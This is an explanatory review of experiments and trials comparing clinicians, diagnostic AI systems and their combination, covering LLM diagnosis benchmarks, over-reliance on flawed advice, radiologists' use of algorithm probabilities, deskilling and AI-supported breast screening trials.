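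The gap between MAI-DxO and physicians depends on what the physicians could use. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, physicians scored 36% on the NEJM cases with textbooks and web search, and 22% without them. MAI-DxO was therefore a little over twice as accurate as physicians who had these resources, and nearly four times as accurate as those who did not. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that in Microsoft's 2025 version of the test, all the physicians worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, and scored 19.9%.

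The physicians were also generalists. A hospital would normally send such difficult cases to a specialist or a team, and neither took part, so the 36% is a poor estimate of how well the existing system handles rare diseases. The 33-point gap on the emergency cases is more informative because those cases are closer to a generalist's ordinary work.

Stronger underlying LLMs account for a large part of the system's improvement in accuracy, and the panel adds more, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the 2025 version, the panel raised the accuracy of various companies' models by an average of 11 points. A hospital that compared doctors with last year's model could therefore reach an outdated conclusion even if it copied Microsoft's method exactly.

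Google has tested later versions of AMIE in conversations with actors. Each actor learns a patient's story and answers questions in a text chat, without knowing whether a physician or the AI is asking. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarises the results. In a study by Tu and colleagues (2025) with 159 scenarios and 20 primary care physicians, AMIE had the right diagnosis among its first three in 90% of cases, compared with 76% for the physicians. Saab and colleagues (2026) added skin photographs, ECGs and medical documents, and the figures were 80% for AMIE and 68% for the physicians.

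A third study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), followed simulated patients over several visits. Liévin and colleagues gave the AI system AMIE and 21 physicians 100 scenarios, along with clinical guidelines and lists of drugs. Graders found 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians'.

These studies test the AI better than written vignettes do, because it has to take the patient's history itself. But the physicians were not used to live text chat, while an LLM always works in that format. They also could not examine the patient, hear a breathless voice or see somebody wince. The results are good evidence that AMIE can run a text consultation well, but weaker evidence that it would do better than the same physicians in a clinic.

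In an experiment by Ferber and colleagues (2026), an AI worked through simulated emergency visits inside an electronic record system. On 311 cases that 10 physicians also assessed, the AI made the right diagnosis in 87.8% and the physicians in 78.1%. The AI was also better at gathering information, requesting 53.5% of the relevant procedures compared with the physicians' 38.3%. However, the researchers generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries, which hospital staff write after making a diagnosis.

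These studies of newer models show that AI alone often does better than a clinician alone on simulated cases. None of them included clinicians advised by the AI, so a hospital choosing between AI alone and a clinician who uses the same AI would need evidence from a different experiment.

### Experiments in which the combination did well

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens while the doctor talks to the patient. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An LLM generated each patient's answers, following one of 40 difficult vignettes. In randomly selected consultations, the doctor could see the assistant's suggested diagnoses and questions, which changed as the conversation went on.

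At the end of each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 75% of consultations with the assistant (105 of 140) and 65% without it (78 of 120). After adjusting for differences between physicians and cases, the researchers estimated a gain of 12.3 percentage points, with an interval from 2.7 to 22.6. The gain was smaller and uncertain when only the physician's first diagnosis counted. Consultations with the assistant took about 35 seconds longer. These consultations tested augmentation in a setting much closer to a real appointment than a written case.

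Physicians without the assistant could not use any references, so the gain might be smaller if they had a search engine. At least one author was affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong answer first in 29 of 51 consultations. Physicians who could not see it made the same mistake in 19 of 47, presumably because the case was misleading. The difference of about 16 points may be due to chance or to *over-reliance*, which means accepting the algorithm's output when it is wrong.

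The assistant appeared to raise accuracy most in the hardest quarter of cases, by 44 points, and to lower it slightly in the easiest quarter. This pattern is partly an artefact. The researchers called a case hard if unaided physicians in the same trial had done badly on it, and only about three unaided physicians saw each case. If all three happened to miss a diagnosis they would usually make, the case would count as hard, and physicians with the assistant would look better even if the assistant had no effect.

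The trial found no synergy either. Physicians with the assistant did about as well as the assistant's own suggestions, though the margin of error was wide. Those suggestions do not exactly represent AI alone, because the assistant worked from a conversation that a doctor was directing. It might have done better or worse if it had questioned the patient itself.

Stronger evidence for combining clinicians and algorithms comes from merging their answers statistically. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller and colleagues used 2,133 vignettes for which physicians had supplied 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. They asked five LLMs for lists on the same cases and used a formula to combine them with the physicians' lists.

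A simple formula of this kind gives a diagnosis 1 point for each list that ranks it first, 1/2 for each that ranks it second and 1/3 for each that ranks it third. Suppose a physician lists a blood clot in the lung, then pneumonia, then heart failure, and an LLM lists pneumonia, then pleurisy, then a blood clot in the lung. The clot scores 1 + 1/3 = 1.33 and pneumonia scores 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, so the combined answer is pneumonia. The physician and the LLM make their lists independently, and neither can overrule the result.

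Groups that mixed physicians and LLMs were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single LLMs and groups of LLMs. This synergy appeared across far more cases than the three trials of advised clinicians had combined. Zöller and colleagues attribute it to physicians and LLMs making different kinds of errors, the condition that the theory of combined judgements requires.

The result supports getting the doctor's and the LLM's diagnoses independently before combining them. It does not show that a doctor who reads an LLM's answer and then decides will do equally well. Fusion also takes as much of the doctor's time as unaided diagnosis, and more if the formula needs several doctors. It is also unclear whether the gain would persist with better models. When an LLM misses a quarter of diagnoses, physicians have many chances to supply the right one, but if a newer model misses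 only 5%, they can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, and they may find those cases hard too.

### Somebody has already chosen the facts

Whoever tries to solve a vignette doesn't have to question or examine the patient, order tests or decide which results are worth mentioning, because a clinician has already done that work. This problem affects almost every experiment described here, though to different degrees.

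The 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues used six carefully prepared short cases. Four physicians reviewed a collection of 105, each reading at least 50, and looked for cases that were neither too simple nor exceedingly rare. They then edited out phrases that would give the answer away, such as "livedo reticularis", a term that points to particular diseases, which they replaced with a description of a purple, red, lacy rash. The text included the history, the physical examination and early laboratory results. The NEJM cases are longer, at about 1,000 words, and McDuff and colleagues describe them as puzzles with enough clues for a specialist to reach the answer. A new patient's account may lack those clues, because the patient may leave out the important symptom and talk at length about irrelevant ones.

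Tidy facts inflate doctors' scores too, but they probably inflate the AI's more. An LLM is very good at interpreting text, and a vignette removes the parts of the job that a doctor might do better, such as noticing that a patient looks ill or that an answer sounds evasive. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that curated cases may overstate how well AI would do with messier data.

Vignettes also put centaurs at a disadvantage. In the earlier chest pain example, a woman's doctor was worried by how she described her pain. A vignette would give that description to both the doctor and the AI, or to neither. The doctor would then know nothing about the patient that the AI did not, and would have fewer good reasons to override it. As with the transplant survey at the Mayo Clinic, a failure to find synergy under these conditions is weak evidence that there would be none at the bedside. The fusion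 result of Zöller and colleagues is more impressive because it appeared even though everyone was reading the same text.

Several of the newer designs reduce the problem. MAI-DxO has to ask for information and order tests, and AMIE has to interview a simulated patient. The Boston study used emergency records as staff had written them, and the AI's lead was widest at triage, when the record contained the least. This is some evidence that AI can do well on cases that haven't been carefully prepared. But a nurse had already spoken to the patient and written the note, and a published case or an actor's script contains only what its author thought worth including. None of these experiments required the AI to find the facts in an unscripted conversation with someone who was ill.

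### When laypeople supply the facts

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people without medical training give an LLM the facts of a case. They gave each of 1,298 members of the public one of ten medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a family doctor or calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group could use any source they liked.

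When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models did worse, evidently because much of the models' medical knowledge did not reach them in the conversation. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

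The loss of about 60 points on naming the condition suggests how much a test can overstate an LLM's usefulness when the LLM is given the complete case. An algorithm that cares for patients without a clinician would depend on what patients tell it, and they don't know which details matter. A system that asks good questions, as Google designed AMIE to do, might recover some of the loss. The three LLMs were general chatbots from 2024, and newer ones may also ask better questions.

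However, the participants were describing someone else's illness. A person with a headache can say whether it came on suddenly, whether light makes it worse and whether it feels like the one they had last year. A participant who has only read a short description must guess or say they don't know when the chatbot asks about anything the description leaves out. They also have less reason to persist, because their own health is not at stake. Real patients might therefore get much more from the same LLM.

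The control group had the same handicap, so the comparison was fair for people in this position. But the handicap could easily have hurt the LLM users more, because follow-up questions are one of a chatbot's main advantages over a search engine. The objection is a good reason not to treat 34.5% as an estimate of how well patients would do with their own symptoms.

Patients would not necessarily do well. The scenarios gave participants a short, clear account of what was wrong, whereas a real patient may be frightened or confused, may have had a symptom for so long that it no longer seems worth mentioning, or may be too embarrassed to mention it. These problems would make the LLM's advice worse, but patients' direct knowledge of their symptoms would make it better. An experiment with assigned scenarios can't show which effect is larger. To find out, researchers have to let people consult an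 AI about their own illness, as some of the trials in working clinics do.

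## How clinicians use an algorithm's advice

A clinician who receives an algorithm's advice can lose accuracy by rejecting advice that is right (under-use) or accepting advice that is wrong (over-reliance). Either mistake makes it harder for the clinician and algorithm together to meet the override condition and beat the algorithm alone.

The same habit can cause both mistakes. Suppose a doctor treats anyone whose risk she puts above 20%, and always moves her estimate a third of the way toward the algorithm's. She sees a man and a woman, neither of whom has the disease. For the man, she estimates 50% and the algorithm 2%, so she comes down to 34% and still treats him. For the woman, she estimates 10% and the algorithm 55%, so she goes up to 25% and treats a patient she wouldn't have treated on her own estimate. If she trusted the algorithm much more, she would correctly leave the man untreated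 but would still treat the woman unnecessarily.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested clinicians on difficult written cases of kidney disease and found that the main problem was under-use of the AI's advice. Clinicians had the right diagnosis among their first three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. Access to the AI therefore closed about half of the gap between unaided clinicians and GPT-5. The AI's advice rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one.

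### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how radiologists use an algorithm's advice. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The algorithm, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each of several findings. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the algorithm's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's history, or all three. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the algorithm used.

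One group of 159 radiologists read X-rays from a different set of 15 patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The other 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the algorithm and then again with it. The repeated readings let the researchers measure how much the advice changed a radiologist's reading of the same X-ray.

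Five chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history, set the reference standard. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with experts, who could all make the same mistake. The main results cover two broad findings: patches of lung that contain something other than air, and an abnormal outline of the heart and the centre of the chest.

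The algorithm had a higher AUC (85%) than 78% of the radiologists. A formula fitted to both the algorithm's and the radiologists' probabilities reached 88%, so combining them could improve on the algorithm alone. The algorithm's advice reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and its own by 18%. But it brought them no closer to the experts on average, and reading took about 4% longer. The patient's history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

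Distrust and lack of effort don't explain this result well. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the algorithm was inaccurate, and offering a random subset of them a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

Gains and losses from the algorithm's advice cancel out in the average. The advice improved the radiologists' readings when the algorithm gave a probability close to zero, but made them worse when it gave a middling probability. On average, 48% of the radiologists did better with advice.

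Agarwal and colleagues also report that advice made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure and less accurate when they had been confident that a finding was absent. This evidence is weaker, because some of the pattern could appear without advice. A radiologist who gives an unusually low probability on one reading will tend to give a higher one on the next by chance. Because most findings are absent, the higher probability will usually look worse. The comparison by the algorithm's own probability doesn't have this problem, because that number stays the same between readings.

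### Double-counting the X-ray

To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines the two opinions. The model uses odds, the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the algorithm's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more often the algorithm gives that probability when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal reader would set *b* and *d* to 1 and count only the evidence that the algorithm adds to what the reader already knows. The researchers call it *automation neglect* when *b* is smaller than *d*, and *automation bias* when *b* is larger. They also tested for what they call *signal dependence neglect*, which is double-counting the information that both opinions take from the same X-ray.

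The best-fitting model included both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect. Its estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the algorithm's evidence about 30% as much weight as their own. Some of that reduction is sensible because the two opinions overlap, but *b* was still only 0.53 in a version of the model where radiologists correctly allowed for the overlap.

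Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of patients have a finding. A radiologist sees a hazy patch on an X-ray and puts the chance at 50%, while the algorithm gives 40%. Because 40% is twice the usual rate, she takes it as further evidence that the finding is present. If she gave the advice full weight, her estimate would rise to 73%, but she gives it a weight of 0.26, so her estimate rises to 56%. But suppose the algorithm usually gives about 70% when an X-ray has a patch like this one. Then 40% is evidence against the finding, so besides giving the advice too little weight, she raised her estimate when she should have lowered it.

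The radiologists' answers fit this account. When the algorithm's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average after seeing it, although an ideal reader would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a reader who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. Automation neglect alone could not explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still does better than with no advice.

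### Why Agarwal and colleagues would divide the cases

Radiologists don't combine the evidence perfectly. If they did, the best policy would be to give them the algorithm's advice in every case worth their time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared three options at each level of the algorithm's predicted probability: the algorithm alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the algorithm's advice. Advice helped radiologists most when the algorithm was confident that a finding was absent, but the algorithm alone did even better in those cases. When the algorithm was uncertain, radiologists did better without its advice. The advised radiologist was the best choice in only a few cases.

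They then calculated which option to use for each case, assuming that a false alarm is half as bad as a missed finding and that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the algorithm should decide almost every case. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the algorithm's advice. Compared with having radiologists read everything, the policy with the fewest errors would also save about $4.90 per case. With perfect readers, many more cases would go to advised radiologists, so better training could change the recommendation.

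The estimated saving is probably higher than ordinary practice would achieve. The calculation treats one finding at a time, and radiologists would still have to open many of the images to look for others. Also, nobody worked under the policy, and radiologists might read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were hard for the algorithm.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers. The AI would read the cases in which it is confident, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its advice only if they were unsure. The case for showing advice to unsure clinicians rests partly on a comparison that chance can distort.

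### Which clinicians gain from advice

A hospital could also divide cases by clinician if it could tell in advance who benefits from advice. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) looked for predictors of that benefit among the same 227 radiologists, using 15 findings and counting right and wrong answers rather than measuring gaps in probability. On this measure, average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with advice.

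Martin measured each radiologist's unaided accuracy and *calibration*, meaning how closely average confidence matches accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time and 92% confident on average has a gap of 2 points. He calculated both from cases other than the one on which he measured the gain, so that a chance mistake on that case would not be taken for low ability.

Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those one standard deviation less accurate gained about 0.7 points more from advice. Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more. It makes sense that advice helps people who have more errors to correct and who know when they are likely to be wrong. But the calibration result was not statistically significant under a more detailed measure of calibration, or in a subsample of 140 radiologists. Both differences are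 also small, so they are weak evidence for deciding which doctors should have the software.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from LLMs improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Much of the benefit disappeared when the suggestions were biased.

### Advice with planted errors

Real algorithms may make too few serious errors for an experiment to measure over-reliance well, so some researchers introduce errors deliberately. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

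| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was incorrect. The drop in accuracy overstates the harm from bad advice because the left-hand figures include the benefit of good advice. A comparison with unaided readings would measure that harm better.

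*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) compared clinicians' accuracy with and without a model's predictions. In the experiment, 457 clinicians across 13 US states assessed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Compared with unaided diagnosis, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed that the biased models were relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Seeing these explanations alongside the biased predictions improved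 clinicians' accuracy only slightly.

Bad advice therefore lowered accuracy by more than twice as much as good advice raised it. If those figures held in practice and all errors mattered equally, advice would raise average accuracy as long as the model was biased for fewer than about 28% of patients. Clinicians would still make more errors with those patients, which would be especially worrying if they all belonged to one group, such as the very old.

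Training may not prevent over-reliance on AI. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained planted errors. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, which disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited a test that was not in the case.

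Physicians with access to AI advice that was flawed in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was sound throughout. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians consulted the AI, so the average also includes some who did not look at its advice. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap is the benefit of sound advice. All the physicians took the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

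These experiments show that clinicians follow bad advice, but not how much harm this does in practice. That depends on how often real software is wrong and how obvious its errors are, and the researchers chose both for the experiments.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Clinicians are often advised to form their own view before consulting an AI. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 US physicians, using the six vignettes from the 2024 diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues. Some physicians could use the AI from the start. Others answered first with ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which gave its own analysis and summarized where it agreed and disagreed with theirs.

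Physicians scored 75% with ordinary references alone, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (interval from 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the analysis first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the analysis first (interval 1.1 to 16). Those who answered first often kept their answers after seeing the analysis. Their scores on these parts rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

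There was no sign that physicians and AI did better together than AI alone. AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results, both above the physicians' scores. But the physicians came much closer to the AI than in the earlier trial, where the gap was 16 points. Everett and colleagues had written the AI's instructions in advance and showed physicians how to paste in the case. This suggests that poor prompting accounted for some of the earlier gap, although the physicians were different and more of them may have been familiar with AI.

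The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. It was told to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but it received both together. Bihorac reports that, in an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation. Software could avoid the problem by producing its answer before it receives the physician's.

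Other experiments also give little reason to think that answering before seeing the AI's advice protects clinicians when that advice is bad. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a study that planted plausible errors in AI advice. Radiologists who saw the advice first followed it in 65 of 180 such cases (36.1%). Those who read the image first abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). In another experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds with an AI that became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

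Asking for the clinician's view first is still useful because it produces the independent judgement that statistical fusion needs. A hospital could also use the record of these first views to check how often its clinicians' overrides are right.

### Explanations and confidence

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help clinicians spot an algorithm's mistakes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance. In the experiment that AuntMinnieEurope reports, the planted errors misled fewer radiologists when explanations were provided, whichever order the radiologists worked in.

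A map can show which areas of an image influenced an algorithm's output, but not whether the output is right. Such a map could have exposed the bias in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, where the models relied on the wrong areas, but clinicians would have had to notice this and know what it meant. A written explanation from an LLM, by contrast, can make a wrong answer sound convincing.

Showing how confident the algorithm is might help clinicians choose when to override it. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers assessed 100 chest images with advice from an LLM. They tended to decide correctly when the model was highly confident. That does not show that displaying confidence improves decisions, because the model may be right more often when it is confident, or those cases may be easier. The radiologists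 in the study by Agarwal and colleagues saw exact probabilities and still misused the uncertain ones. A hospital could hide uncertain predictions instead of relying on clinicians to discount them.

### Feedback on past cases

Clinicians can't learn when to trust an algorithm if they never find out whether it was right. Berger and colleagues checked the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review, which cover many fields besides medicine, and found that only ten told participants the correct answer after each case. A typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback, so its participants had little chance to learn the algorithm's weaknesses.

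The table gives their estimates of synergy in standard deviations, where zero means that the combination only matched the better of its two parts.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies with AI explanations | 0.30 | −0.31 |

Among people who got explanations, feedback made an estimated difference of 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One plausible reading is that explanations help only people who have learned which ones go with right answers. That could account for some of the disappointing results in medicine, where clinicians usually first saw the explanations during the experiment.

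The evidence is correlational because no study randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. The studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The estimate for explanations with feedback comes from just 24 results, and its interval includes zero.

Good feedback is also much harder to provide in a hospital than in an experiment. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home against an algorithm's advice may never hear what happened next. If the doctor follows the advice and treats the patient, nobody learns whether the treatment was necessary. Berger and colleagues accept that late or noisy feedback can prevent learning. Radiologists might benefit more from feedback, because a later scan or biopsy sometimes shows whether their reading was correct.

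### Loss of skill

Clinicians can correct an algorithm only if they can still do the job without it. The best-known evidence that this ability may fade is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four centres in Poland introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

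This was an observational comparison of two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed. After the software's introduction, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it, also below the earlier unaided rate. Either their skills had declined too fast for the software to make up for it, or something besides skill had changed. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then have all of them work without it.

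Bihorac also describes a randomized experiment with fourth-year medical students in China. Some students had an AI that gave answers on request, some had one that only asked them to explain their reasoning, and some had no AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students tried one difficult case. Of those who had started with the questioning AI, 24.6% diagnosed it correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had no AI.

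The students who could get answers from an AI did no worse than those without one, though they apparently learned less than they could have. The analysis left out 107 of the 496 students, and the study tested skill on a single case, which is a narrow test. The students were also learning to diagnose for the first time, so the result is weak evidence about whether an experienced doctor who uses AI every day would get worse without it.

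## Sharing the reading of medical images

The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues tested often misused an algorithm's advice. A screening programme can partly avoid this problem by using the algorithm to decide how many radiologists, if any, read each scan. Breast screening programmes have tested this approach on far more people than any experiment on advice has.

### Two readers for every mammogram

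A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In many European programmes two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either sees something suspicious, at least two radiologists usually discuss the image. They decide whether to *recall* the woman, which means asking her back for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy.

A second reader finds cancers that the first misses. In 257,671 Danish mammograms, first readers alone caught 63.7% of cancers and double reading caught 73.9%, with a specificity of about 98% for both (*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*). But double reading doubles the work, nearly all of it on healthy women, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

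An algorithm can take over part of this work in several ways:

- It can sort scans by risk, so that one radiologist reads most of them and two read the rest.
- It can replace one of the two readers.
- It can mark suspicious areas, either while the radiologist reads or only after the radiologist has passed the scan as normal.
- It can clear the scans with the lowest risk, which no radiologist then reads.

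### The Swedish MASAI trial

The MASAI trial used AI both to sort mammograms and to mark suspicious areas on them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and for scans that scored 8 or above, they could also display the software's marks after first looking at the scan without them.

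This centaur combines divided work with an advised clinician. Under a set rule, the algorithm in effect replaced the second reader on 92% of scans. At least one radiologist still read every scan, with the algorithm's advice, and had the final say on recall. No arm used AI alone, so the trial can test whether the centaur did better than pairs of radiologists (augmentation) but not whether it did better than the algorithm alone (synergy).

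The detection rates in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, and the other figures from Gommers and colleagues.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

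The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. The trial is therefore good evidence that the programme could use fewer readings without many more interval cancers, but only weak evidence that AI prevents them.

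The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those cancers plus interval cancers, which appear between screenings. The published rates imply that screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups of the same size, so both groups should have had about the same number of tumours. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never.

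There is some evidence that AI-supported reading finds cancers one screening earlier, which may save lives, and also that it finds cancers that would never have caused trouble, which leads to needless treatment. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48). But in the interim results, AI-supported reading also found more cancers *in situ* (60 against 38), which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and sometimes never do.

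The saving in work is much clearer. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the interim report on the first 80,033 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues counted 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the double-reading group (46,345 against 83,231). They did not time the radiologists, but they estimate that one radiologist reading 50 scans an hour would have needed 4.6 fewer months.

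The rule worked because the score placed most of the cancers in a small share of the scans. About 7% of scans scored 10, and they contained 208 of the 244 cancers found. Among the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one in 5,000. If nobody had read those scans, the reading workload would have fallen by about 81% instead of 44%, and the programme would have missed at most six of the cancers it found.

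Lång and colleagues also wanted the score to influence the radiologists, hoping that a low score would discourage needless recalls and a high one would make them look harder. They told the radiologists to recall women whose scans were in the top 1% for risk, except for obvious false alarms. The radiologists recalled only 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. They overrode the algorithm for the other 301, and the interim report came too early to show how many of those women later turned out to have cancer.

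The trial tested the score, the marks and the reading rule together, so it can't show how much each contributed. All the readings took place at one centre, with mostly experienced radiologists, one make of mammography machine and one version of the software. A newer version might sort scans better. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, which used past Norwegian scans, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for an older one. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the scans of women who later had an interval cancer.

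### Replacing one reader in Stockholm

ScreenTrustCAD compared more arrangements than MASAI because every scan had three independent readings. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists and an AI system each read the scans of 55,581 women without seeing the other readings. If any of the three flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it using all the AI's information and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then count the recalls and detected cancers that followed flags from any combination of readers.

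| First readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with AI raised the number of cancers found by 4% (interval 0% to 9%) and slightly lowered recalls. This method uses a simple statistical fusion, where a scan goes forward if either the AI or the radiologist flags it, and clinicians then decide with that advice.

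Compared with the AI as sole first reader, the AI and a radiologist together found 15 more cancers but made 680 more recalls of women who did not have cancer, or about 45 for each extra cancer. Whether that is better depends on the value of finding an extra cancer. Two radiologists found four more cancers than the AI and recalled 764 more women who did not have cancer.

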